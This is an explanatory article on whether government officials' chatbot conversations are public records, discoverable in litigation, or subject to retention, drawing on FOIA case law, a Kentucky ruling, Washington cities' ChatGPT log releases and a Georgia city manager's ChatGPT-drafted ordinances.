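# Are AI Chatbot Conversations Official Records? Public Access, Court Discovery and Retention

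## What makes a chatbot conversation a record

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot answer typed requests in ordinary language, and most store the exchange by default. Government officials use them to draft letters and policies, summarize public comments and think through decisions, and people in private companies use them for much the same things. The stored text can show how a letter or policy came about, sometimes in more detail than anything else on file, so journalists, archivists and opposing lawyers have begun to ask for it. The main American and British laws on government records, public access and court evidence predate chatbots. Whether a conversation counts as an official record therefore depends on how well it fits definitions that legislators and judges wrote for paper and later extended to email.

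### What a session leaves behind

A session is one continuous conversation with a chatbot, in which the user types or uploads prompts and the chatbot returns an output for each. A chat log is the stored text of one or more sessions. The system usually also keeps any uploaded files, the time of each message and the account name, and often a label for the model version. The label is useful because vendors replace their models every few months, and a new model can return a different output for the same prompt.

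Workplace systems often also keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who did what and when. It may show that a planning officer opened Copilot at 9:14 and sent six prompts, but include none of the text. Someone who asks an agency for "the logs" without saying which kind can receive only the audit trail, which is nearly useless for finding out what was said.

Where a chatbot conversation is stored and who can access it depend on the account. A consumer account is one a person opens on the vendor's public terms, outside the employer's control. The vendor stores the log, the user can read and delete it, and the employer can get it only through the user. The vendor also keeps some rights over the log. NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general, summarized a privilege case in which the court relied on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, which allowed Anthropic to train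 its models on what consumers typed unless they opted out, and to disclose it in response to valid legal process.

With an enterprise account, the employer holds the contract, and its administrator can usually set how long the system keeps sessions and can export them. The employer therefore has access to the text even though it is stored on a vendor's machines. Seattle's policy makes this access a condition of purchase by requiring any approved AI system to let staff retrieve and export all prompts and outputs.

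A vendor may keep a copy of a chat for a while after the user deletes it, and may do the same with a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to purge both kinds from its systems within about 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (Choi, 2026) advises California agencies that they may have to disclose a chat if they can retrieve it, even if the employee never saved it and the only copy is in a vendor's logs.

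### Three bodies of law

Three bodies of law apply to that stored text. Records law determines what an institution must create and keep, and for how long, and access law covers what the public may see. Discovery law governs the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other side or third parties to provide relevant evidence. Only litigants can use discovery, but it applies to private companies and individuals as well as governments.

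The Federal Records Act requires the head of each US federal agency to document the agency's decisions and essential transactions. Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, a federal record is recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives under federal law or in connection with public business. The information must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation" as evidence of the government's activities or for the value of the data in it. Duplicates kept only for convenience are not records.

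A work session on a chatbot easily meets the first half of this definition. Whether it is "appropriate for preservation" is a matter of judgment. A session in which an official has a chatbot correct the commas in a memo is poor evidence of anything the government did. But if the official has it rank three sites for a clinic and then follows the ranking, the session may be the only evidence of why the site was chosen. Agencies decide first, but since 2014 the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, has been able to decide for all of them with a binding determination. The National Archives has since issued a memo on AI material. Records need not be kept forever. A retention schedule, which the agency submits to the Archivist for approval, sets how long each class of records must be kept and when staff may destroy it.

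The US federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to "agency records" but doesn't really define the phrase. The working test comes from the Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). A publisher of tax news sought district court decisions that the Justice Department's Tax Division had received in its own cases. The Department objected, in part because the decisions came from courts, which FOIA does not cover. The Court ruled for the publisher and set two requirements. The agency must have created or obtained the material, and it must control the material when the request arrives, meaning that the material came into its possession "in the legitimate conduct of its official duties". In a dispute, the agency must prove that the material is not an agency record.

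The Court built this test from two 1980 cases that requesters had lost. In *Kissinger*, summaries of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls as a White House adviser did not become State Department records just because he later kept them in an office there. In *Forsham*, federal grants had paid for a private research group's study, and the agencies had a right to ask for its raw data. The data still fell outside FOIA, because the law does not cover records that an agency has a right to obtain but has not obtained.

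*Forsham* probably helps an agency whose chat logs sit only with a vendor less than it first appears to, because nobody at the agencies in that case had created the data, whereas an official who types a prompt at work has. Control is harder to establish. Under an enterprise account, the agency can export the log. According to the FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, FOIA's definition of a record also covers information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management", but it is debatable whether a vendor that stores sessions as a by-product of its service does so for that purpose. A consumer account involves no government contract, and the requester has to persuade a court that the employee's control counts as the agency's.

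The *Tax Analysts* test also doesn't require a record to be "appropriate for preservation". A trivial session that an agency could lawfully have deleted is therefore subject to FOIA if it still exists.

The UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request recorded information, in any form, that a public authority "holds" when the request arrives. An authority holds information it has itself, unless it has it only on behalf of someone else, and it also holds information that another person keeps on its behalf. The provision on information kept by another person fits a vendor storing a department's chatbot sessions under contract better than the American wording does. A minister's consumer chatbot account is less clear, because the answer depends on whether the minister was using it for the department's business or for party or private purposes.

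For civil suits in US federal courts the tests are in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. Under Rule 26(b)(1) a party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider:

- the importance of the issues and the amount of money at stake
- each side's resources and its access to the information
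- how far the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

Rule 34 extends the duty to everything in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and Rule 45 lets a litigant compel documents from a nonparty, such as the chatbot's vendor. The litigant doesn't have to show that the log documents a decision or that the public has any interest in it. A dismissed employee can reasonably demand the three sessions in which a manager worked on the dismissal letter, but a demand for every manager's entire chat history would probably fail as disproportionate. Even relevant chats may be protected from disclosure if they are confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice (attorney-client privilege) or material prepared because of expected litigation (work product).

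### Exemptions

Access laws have exemptions, which let agencies withhold information the law otherwise covers. US FOIA has nine, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, has repeated the Supreme Court's instruction to read them narrowly. Exemption 5 matters most here. It covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a litigant could not ordinarily obtain, and it includes the deliberative process exemption, which protects internal advice and discussion before a decision. To withhold a chat log on this ground, an agency must show that the exchange preceded a decision and was part of the reasoning toward it. It must also explain how a conversation with a company's software is a memorandum within or between agencies.

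Kentucky's attorney general, whose office decides disputes under the state's access law, considered a similar question in *25-ORD-365* (2025). Josh Wood had requested the ChatGPT histories of the Louisville mayor's office from January 1, 2025 onward. The city refused, citing a state exemption for notes and preliminary drafts. Wood argued that prompts go to an outside entity, so they are not the frank internal discussion the exemption protects, and that chats stop being preliminary once the city adopts them in a final action.

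The office rejected both. It regarded ChatGPT as a tool for employees, much like a yellow pad, so it classed the prompts as notes. It classed the outputs as drafts because Louisville's policy requires a person to review every output, which meant none could be the city's final word. In its view, a first draft stays exempt even after the final version comes out.

The reasoning about prompts is fairly conventional. The reasoning about outputs is weaker, because a policy that requires review does not establish that anyone reviewed a particular output. An official who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a letter unchanged has made it final, regardless of the policy. The office left room for this in a footnote, declining to rule that an output could never record a final action. In *“Preliminary” by Policy*, a commentary for the *Kentucky Law Journal*, Brummett (2026) considers the decision doctrinally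 sound but observes that a carefully written policy may let an agency shield its use of AI from the public. Brummett then advises agencies writing such a policy to require human review, forbid copying and pasting, and define AI use as help with drafting.

### One log, different answers

A chat log can pass one of these tests and fail another, and Washington State offers an example. In *Open the Pod Bay Doors*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, Sarah Doar concludes that prompts are most likely public records. Her argument relies on *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), in which a state appeals court held that automatic logs of internet use on county computers were public records because employees used the internet to do their work. That reasoning extends easily to prompts that the system saves.

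But Doar also concludes that agencies most likely do not have to keep them. No retention schedule dealt with prompts specifically, and the closest one covered browser histories, which staff may destroy once the agency no longer needs them. The state archivist's guidance of June 2024 similarly treats the use of a chatbot as a sounding board as transitory, though a longer period might apply if the output goes into an ordinance or a strategic plan. Staff may therefore delete an ordinary brainstorming session before anyone requests it, but if a record still exists on the day a request arrives, the agency has to produce it, even if its retention period has run out.

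Louisville, by contrast, had the logs but did not have to release them. The attorney general's office quoted an older opinion that staff may also keep or destroy such notes as they please. But if a developer sued the city in federal court over a permit that the mayor's staff had discussed with ChatGPT, the exemption in the access law would not settle whether the city had to hand over the sessions. The developer could demand them as relevant and proportional. The city could still claim deliberative process privilege, but that privilege is qualified, and a judge can override it if the litigant's need is strong enough. A private company's chat log normally meets neither of the government tests, but it can still be shown to a jury.

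### Litigation holds and lost chats

The developer's lawsuit would also require staff to stop deleting relevant chats. Once a suit is pending or reasonably expected, a party has to suspend normal deletion of anything relevant, which lawyers call a litigation hold. *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* reproduces the federal rules committee's explanation that a party may not let an automatic system keep running in order to destroy information it must preserve. For chatbots, that means lengthening the retention setting on an enterprise account, exporting the relevant sessions and telling staff not to use temporary chats on the subject. Consumer accounts are harder to preserve because the employer may not know they exist. JD Supra's *Questions to AI Models May Be Discoverable* recommends that hold letters ask whether anyone has had relevant conversations with an AI.

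Losing or destroying evidence that one had a duty to keep is spoliation. For electronic evidence in federal court, Rule 37(e) has governed the consequences since December 2015. A judge can act only if:

1. the party should have preserved the information for the lawsuit,
2. the information is gone because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and
3. no further discovery can restore or replace it.

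If the loss has prejudiced the other side, the judge may then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge may impose the most severe sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. These sanctions are presuming that the missing information was unfavorable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, dismissing the case, and entering a default judgment. Several federal appeals courts had previously treated negligence as sufficient for some of these.

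*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, analyzes the rule's wording, and much of the analysis applies to chatbots. Information that survives somewhere else is not "lost", so Rule 37(e) may not apply to an employee who deletes a chat if the vendor still has a copy that the other side can get. A contractual right to obtain data from a third party counts as control, so an employer with an enterprise account is responsible for what it lets the vendor erase. Violating a separate retention duty, such as a government records schedule, does not by itself prove spoliation, although a judge may infer intent from it. A schedule that permits deletion does not excuse it once the duty to preserve has begun.

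### How email and text messages became records

Courts have applied old definitions of a record to new technology before. Scott Armstrong, a former *Washington Post* reporter, sued the government in January 1989, on the last day of the Reagan administration. He had learned that officials were systematically destroying email, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The government argued that it had told employees to print any message that qualified as a record, and that it kept the printouts. The D.C. Circuit rejected that defense in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993). A printout could omit who had received a message and when, and because the two versions often differed in this way, the electronic one remained a record after printing. According to *Preservation of Email Required under Federal Records Act* (2004), a summary of the case, the court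 also refused to treat the electronic messages as "extra copies". The National Archives then wrote rules on electronic messages for all federal agencies.

An official who pastes an output into a memo and files the memo is doing roughly what those employees did when they printed their messages. The memo omits the prompt, the rejected outputs, the times and the model version. *Armstrong* does not make every session a record, however. It concerned substantive messages that already met the statutory definition, and a session must also meet that definition.

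Washington's Supreme Court considered private phones in *Nissen v. Pierce County* (2015). Glenda Nissen, a county employee, had asked for records from the cell phone of the county prosecutor, Mark Lindquist, who had bought the phone and paid the monthly bill. The county released redacted call and text logs from the phone company, according to K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Applies Public Records Act* (2015). MRSC's *The PRA Applies to Work-Related Texting on a Personal Cell Phone* reports that the court held unanimously that texts an employee sends or receives "in the employee's official capacity" are public records of the employer, whoever owns the phone. The court did not extend this to the phone company's logs, which the county had never used in its business. A chatbot vendor's log is more like the texts than the phone company's logs, because it contains the conversation itself.

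California's Supreme Court reached a similar result for private accounts in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017). A requester wanted messages about downtown redevelopment, including those in the personal accounts of the mayor and council members. The city responded that it had no access to those accounts. The court held that a message that relates in some substantive way to public business does not stop being a public record because an official sent it from a personal account. The city could meet its duty by having employees search their own accounts. The D.C. Circuit ruled similarly in 2016, holding that an agency head's work email did not fall outside FOIA merely because it was kept in a private account.

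There seems to be little reason to treat a consumer chatbot account differently, and the California statute strengthens the argument because it covers writings that an agency has "prepared, used, or retained". Choi points out that employees prepare prompts, agencies use outputs, and someone may retain the logs. The one real difference is that a chatbot session involves only one person, whereas emails and texts pass between people. An agency can therefore accept everything in *Nissen* and *San Jose* and still maintain, as Louisville did, that the session is a set of notes.

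### No court ruling yet

In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg wrote in September that no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state access law to officials' conversations with chatbots, and none seems to have done so by early December. Zansberg thinks judges should first decide whether the log is a record and then whether an exemption applies, as they did with earlier media, and he expects chats about official functions to count as records. A summary of the article that Reason reprinted includes a forecast less favorable to requesters, that poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege will shape future disputes.

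The existing rulings come from administrative bodies. One is Kentucky's, which Wood had 30 days to challenge in court. Pennsylvania's open records agency issued another in February 2026, and it will probably keep many state employees' chats from the public, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). Judges have meanwhile ordered the release of chat logs by other legal routes. In early December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of a mass shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT in lawsuits against OpenAI by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). But the shooter was a private user and the order came in a suit against the vendor, so it does not settle how much of an official's chats the public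 may see.

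## Washington cities release thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs

Cities in Washington State were releasing chat logs well before Kentucky's attorney general upheld Louisville's refusal. The largest release came in 2025, after Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of their employees' ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. In *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) compared the logs with the letters, plans and speeches that employees had used ChatGPT to write, so readers could see how much of each came from the chatbot.

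### Requests to police departments in 2023

Rose Terse had made a similar request two years earlier through MuckRock, a website for filing and publishing records requests. In April 2023, Terse asked Seattle's police for all ChatGPT sessions that employees had held on city-owned devices since March 1. The correspondence, published as *ChatGPT chat history* (Terse, 2023), shows that the department collected chats from its employees and released them in two installments, in June and August, charging $1.25 for each.

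In July Terse sent a broader request to other police departments. It asked for any policy on ChatGPT and added sessions "used in job-related functions", which would include work done on an employee's own phone. The city of Kent answered a day later that it had found nothing. *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)* (Terse, 2023) shows that Terse then asked how the city had searched, since other departments had generally needed more than a day. Kent reopened the request and, two weeks after its first answer, released chats and a list of the exemptions it had applied. It had blacked out one employee's sessions that did not concern city business, and said it had no policy in effect. Kent had probably not asked its employees for chats before giving its first answer.

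### How the cities collected the logs

Sanford's wording seems to have been close to Terse's. The newsletter foiaday (2026) adapted Sanford's request for police agencies in Illinois, and its version asks for sessions on "employer-owned devices or used in job-related functions". It also includes instructions for the employees who do the searching. They open ChatGPT's settings and choose to export their data under data controls, and OpenAI emails them a link to a file containing their chat history. Some of the logs Sanford received end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export the history.

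The cities needed their employees' help because they had not supplied most of the accounts. Everett paid for standard ChatGPT subscriptions for four people, and other staff used the free version.

Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, with logs from nearly every department. Seattle was still releasing its logs in installments when Sanford published his findings on August 31, 2025. Seattle does not authorize employees to use ChatGPT, but its logs showed that some had tried it, mainly to draft emails, presentations and grant applications, according to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026). One asked for a "more persuasive" version of a request for state funding. Employees who export such logs are also reporting that they broke the rules, so some may not have come forward.

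Records officers redacted some of the logs before release. In a companion article, Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, gives the reasons:

- A Bellingham IT employee had pasted in the city's code for tracking homeless encampments, and releasing it could have exposed the city to cyberattack.
- A Bellingham detective's chats included information about an open case.
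- Some Everett police chats contained performance reviews.
- Several other logs contained personal information from employee files that the employees had a right to keep private.

Many other logs contained sensitive personal details that did not meet the legal threshold for redaction. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, said the city trains staff not to put confidential information into these tools.

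### What the logs showed

Most of the logs show employees using ChatGPT for mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. The more interesting logs are those Sanford could match to a finished document, such as a letter that Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, sent in support of the Lummi Nation's unsuccessful application for a state grant to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Lund's assistant gave ChatGPT the state's request for proposals, asked it to write the letter, and told it to include facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output.

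Sanford's two articles give enough detail to compare several other documents with the outputs behind them.

| Document | What the employee asked for | How much of the output remained |
|---|---|---|
| Everett mayor's letter urging a congressman to co-sponsor a police drone bill | A letter, in a three-sentence prompt | All of it |
| Bellingham's reply to a resident's complaint about unplowed snow | A response acknowledging the concerns but noting that crews had been out | All of it, with four words added |
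| Letters of support for Everett's application for $7 million in federal housing funds | More than 20 individualized letters | Almost all of the 23 letters submitted were nearly identical to the output |
| Bellingham's draft AI policy | An example policy for a city government, and answers to many later questions | Seven of ten guiding principles appear partly copied |
| Everett mayor's speech at a transit meeting | A speech | The speech she gave was only vaguely similar |

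A log shows what the chatbot returned, but someone still has to find the final document, or a video in the case of the transit speech, to learn what the official used.

Both mayors said staff review ChatGPT's output, and the logs partly support this. An employee updating Everett's comprehensive plan, which guides the city's long-term development, had ChatGPT sort public comments by theme. ChatGPT described 29 of them as showing "significant concerns" about rapid development. The employee read the comments, found them generally supportive of more housing, and objected. Staff also caught airport statistics and a state law that ChatGPT had invented. Everett's council later approved updates to the plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no factual errors in the published version.

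The reply about the snow is harder to reconcile with Lund's description of ChatGPT's drafts to residents as a springboard, with critical thinking to follow. After Sanford showed her the log, Bre Garcia, the resident who had complained about dangerous roads, said she had been "totally dismissed". The four words the employee added show little sign of thought about her complaint, though they don't prove that the employee gave it none.

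### The billing contract

The logs also led to an allegation of misconduct. In January 2025 Bellingham put an employee in charge of replacing its utility billing software. After demonstrations by five vendors, staff from three departments narrowed the choice to VertexOne, a Houston company, and Origin SmartCity. The employee wrote that everyone preferred VertexOne's technology by far, and asked the purchasing manager whether the city could avoid competitive bidding by using another city's contract. The manager said no. The employee then drafted the request for proposals with ChatGPT's help, along with a matrix of requirements for bidders to fill in.

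KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the employee asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". ChatGPT returned five, each with an explanation of why it would help VertexOne, and two appear verbatim in the final requirements matrix. After ChatGPT noted that Origin SmartCity relied partly on third-party software, the employee also wanted to require that the product not be built on another company's platform. The next prompt was "tailor this requirement to exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so." The resulting text also went into the matrix verbatim. At least 16 of the matrix's 350 requirements matched text in the logs.

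Thirteen companies applied. The selection committee, which included the employee, gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin SmartCity 190, though VertexOne's bid was about $1 million higher. Lund approved the five-year, $2.7 million contract on June 17, 2025.

The prompts are good evidence of the employee's intent, which is usually hard to prove in such cases. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, told KNKX that people tend to write biased requirements in technical language that hides the bias from outsiders, so whistleblowers expose most cases. He called the exchanges a "major red flag" but said he could not reach a legal conclusion without all the facts. In a radio interview, NWPB's *Unpacked* (2026), Sanford said that detecting the case probably would not have been possible without public records.

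The logs are much weaker evidence that the prompts changed the result. Staff had preferred VertexOne before anyone wrote the requirements, and every committee member gave it full marks in every category except cost. Nothing in the records suggested that the employee had a financial interest in the outcome.

Bellingham brought in an independent investigator soon after the reporters asked for comment in December 2025. Lund called the allegations very serious but said an initial assessment suggested there was more context than the records showed. The city expected the investigation to finish in early 2026 but does not seem to have published any findings.

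### Missing labels and new policies

None of the records Sanford reviewed included a disclosure that AI had helped write them. Under Washington's guidance, AI-generated content should be labeled with the chatbot model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the output. If employees followed it, the prompt would be on file with the document even after the chat session was gone.

But WaTech, the state's technology agency, wrote that guidance, *State Agency Generative AI Guidelines* (2023), for state agencies. Tim Schermetzler, a lawyer who writes a column for Washington's public ports, noted in October 2025 that no law required such labels, so Bellingham probably broke no rule. Everett had less excuse, because its own IT department had told staff in mid-2024 to label AI material released to outside audiences for policy decisions. The drone letter went out unlabeled the following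 spring. Mayor Cassie Franklin couldn't remember whether anyone had told her that ChatGPT wrote it. She said she was comfortable with her team using AI and thought people would want to know when government uses it.

Lund doubted that labels would be necessary because AI was becoming so common. Burdick argued that employees who review an output take responsibility for it and so have nothing to disclose. Everett's new policy, nearly final in August 2025, would recommend citing AI when it does "more than mere language refinement" and would restrict staff to Microsoft Copilot unless they obtained an exemption.

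Seattle's AI policy, in place since 2023, requires attribution when a final product makes substantial use of AI text. The city's new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused a citywide rollout of Copilot in early 2026. Her administration attributed the pause to a review of priorities, not to the logs. By May she had decided to let all employees use it, as Sanford (2026) reported in *Seattle city employees now allowed to use Microsoft’s AI Copilot chatbot*.

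In response to the reporting, the council of Snohomish County, which includes Everett, decided the county needed an AI policy and began assembling about 40 residents to write one, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. Reporters in other states have filed similar records requests, and Washington logs are now part of *GovChat*, a research collection of government chats.

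### Why the Public Records Act covered the chats

The Washington Public Records Act defines a public record broadly. The main part of the definition, quoted in Schermetzler's *Chatbot Logs & Record Requests* (2025), covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", whatever its form. Like MRSC, Schermetzler concludes that agencies should treat chatbot logs as public records. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion under the separate retention statute, and applies it to both prompts and outputs, including those in personal accounts used for agency business. Together with *Nissen*, the state supreme court's decision on work texts, this left the cities little basis for arguing that records requests did not cover employees' own ChatGPT accounts.

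The act's treatment of drafts probably mattered even more. Washington has a deliberative process exemption, but it ends when the deliberation does. Schermetzler cites *West v. Port of Olympia*, in which a state appeals court held that the exemption no longer protected recommendations about a lease once the port had signed it, even if disclosure might weaken the port in later negotiations with other tenants.

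By the same reasoning, the chats behind the Lummi letter lost any protection when the letter went out, and those about the billing software lost it no later than the day Lund approved the contract. Under the Kentucky ruling, which keeps drafts exempt even then, Bellingham could probably have withheld both. The chats about its AI policy are a closer case even under Washington law, because the policy was still a draft when Sanford's articles appeared. The city might have had grounds to withhold them, but it released them.

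Once a request arrives, staff may not destroy the records it covers. Schermetzler warns that unlawful destruction can be a crime and that officials can lose their office for it.

### Chats that nobody kept

Staff have much more freedom to delete chats before a request arrives. The state still has no retention schedule for AI records, according to MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, so agencies have to classify each chat by its content and purpose. Washington State Archives advises against saving everything, which it calls "a strategy for chaos," in *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024).

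Brainstorming counts as transitory, so employees could probably have deleted these sessions every month without breaking any rule, and Sanford would have received very little from those who did. Some of the histories he obtained went back to 2023, largely because nobody had deleted them.

The records included no chats by elected officials. Lund told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude as mayor, but without logging in, so the chats were not saved. She said the work was "transitory" and that she now makes sure she is logged in. She may be right about routine emails, but she also said AI had helped with proclamations and public speaking. Whether those chats were transitory depends on their contents, which nobody can now check. The public knows how the Lummi letter was written because Lund's assistant had a saved chat history.

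For the same reason, the logs are a poor basis for estimating how many officials use chatbots, or how often. They come mainly from two cities, and from employees who kept and exported their chats. An employee could have deleted embarrassing chats before exporting the rest, though Sanford's reporting doesn't suggest that anyone did. A city that did not control the account would have had trouble noticing the deletion.

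The move to Copilot should make future searches less dependent on employees, because the cities can usually export those chats themselves. It will not help when an official uses a free chatbot without logging in, as Lund did.

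## A Georgia city manager's chat history and the first collection of government logs

The Washington requests covered whatever city employees had typed into ChatGPT. In the fall of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh requested only the chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. He sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Some governments refused, citing legal privileges, and many were still searching when the article appeared on November 25. A handful sent screenshots of a few sessions.

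Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent his entire ChatGPT history. The export contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, or about 56 a month. They came from a free consumer account, so the city could not have exported them without him. Hsieh had asked only about lawmaking, so Spell apparently gave more than he had to.

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents, and Spell has managed it since 2014. He often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that handing grunt work to ChatGPT let him "get out in the field". Hsieh estimates that some or most of the language in a typical recent Kingsland ordinance came from ChatGPT.

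### From DeKalb County's proposal to Kingsland's law

In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a data center coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found a set of rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On December 23 he gave them to ChatGPT with the prompt "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the rules for testing generators.

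Small cities often borrow ordinances from larger neighbors, but DeKalb had not adopted this one. The county postponed a vote until December 16 after residents raised concerns about water and energy, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *DeKalb County delays vote on zoning for data centers*. Its commission unanimously rejected the rules the following June, WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports. Kingsland had passed its version three months earlier.

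Spell submitted the ordinance to the council, which approved it 3-0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member called it "really good work" and admitted not knowing who had put it together. Nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written any of the text, and Kingsland has no documented policy on using AI, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

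The ordinance included a 500-foot setback from residential zoning (reducible to 300 feet in some cases), closed-loop cooling, day and night noise limits, and plans for power and water, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). It allowed major data centers only on land zoned light or heavy industrial, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). Nobody in Kingsland removed the phrase, which may have come from DeKalb's text. Spell pasted that text into ChatGPT, so anyone with the log can check whether the chatbot copied the district or invented it.

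The ordinance also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. The council might have examined that clause more closely if it had known that the city manager had written the draft with a chatbot.

### The missing public hearing

Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision, and Kingsland had not held one. Spell learned of the omission in April at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law."

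This is weaker evidence than the Bellingham prompts, in which an employee asked for wording to exclude a bidder before the city had chosen one, even though it looks like an admission. Spell typed his prompt weeks after the vote, on the day he learned of the problem, so it isn't evidence that he knew in March that the city needed a hearing. It does show that he worried about how the email would read, but he may have written it because he believed the city had broken the law or because he thought a clumsy draft conceded too much.

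Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. That position is hard to defend because the ordinance sets out which zoning districts may contain data centers, though no court seems to have ruled on the question.

The missing hearing had also come to light before the prompt did. In early May, critics were already saying that the process might have violated state public meeting laws, according to The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). In a public notice at about the same time, Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The council later rescinded it, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026). Months later, the logs revealed who had written the ordinance and how Spell had tried to explain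 it.

By then, the rules had nearly been applied for the first time. Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked to rezone almost 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centers. The commander of the nearby naval submarine base asked the city to wait, citing the area's water and electricity supply, and Tovey withdrew the application on May 4, according to The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026).

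Officials can make the same mistake without a chatbot. Jones County, also in Georgia, had to rescind its data center ordinances in 2025 after doubts arose about whether it had advertised them in time. One participant thought the planning and zoning stage "was probably rushed", according to GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025). A developer there also proposed rezoning hundreds of acres soon after the rules passed, then withdrew when residents objected. Haste may therefore explain the missing hearing in Kingsland more than ChatGPT does, although a tool that drafts an ordinance in under a minute makes it easier to rush.

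### Policies from a single prompt

Some of Spell's other documents took much less work. Cities commonly adopt a policy on complying with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, quotes Spell's instruction to "write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland". The city passed the output four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute. ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to write a policy on the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate pregnant employees.

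Neither example is very damning, because much of any such policy restates federal law, and a city lawyer who started from a template might have changed no more than Spell did. The risk is higher when the text sets local terms, as Kingsland's ordinance on water backflow did. Backflow is water flowing from a customer's pipes back into the public supply, which can contaminate it. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

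The city's water superintendent did not recognize one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake, Downing reports. Raw Story adds that, according to the superintendent, the package's annual $25 registration fee should have been a one-time charge. The log shows that the idea of attaching a fee schedule came from the chatbot, because it contains both the offer and the one-word reply. Nobody could have learned this from the adopted schedule.

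### What the logs can show about human review

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review. He also said that if ChatGPT produces something that meets his needs without editing, the city will use it as written. This makes the claim of human review hard to test, because someone may still have reviewed an ordinance that matches ChatGPT's output exactly.

The AI Governance Institute is more critical, citing sessions as short as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda as an example of oversight failing in practice. But session length measures only the time Spell spent in ChatGPT. He could have read the draft later or sent it to a lawyer. Eleven weeks passed between his first prompt for the data center ordinance and the vote, and even the Title VI policy had four days.

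The errors are better evidence of how well the output was reviewed. Anyone who checked the data center ordinance against Kingsland's zoning map should have noticed that one of its two permitted districts, heavy industrial, did not exist. Anyone who ran the fees past the water superintendent would have heard about the registration charge. Some review may have taken place, but it missed errors that a person with local knowledge would have caught. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context." The heavy industrial district is a small example of output that was not adapted to its local context.

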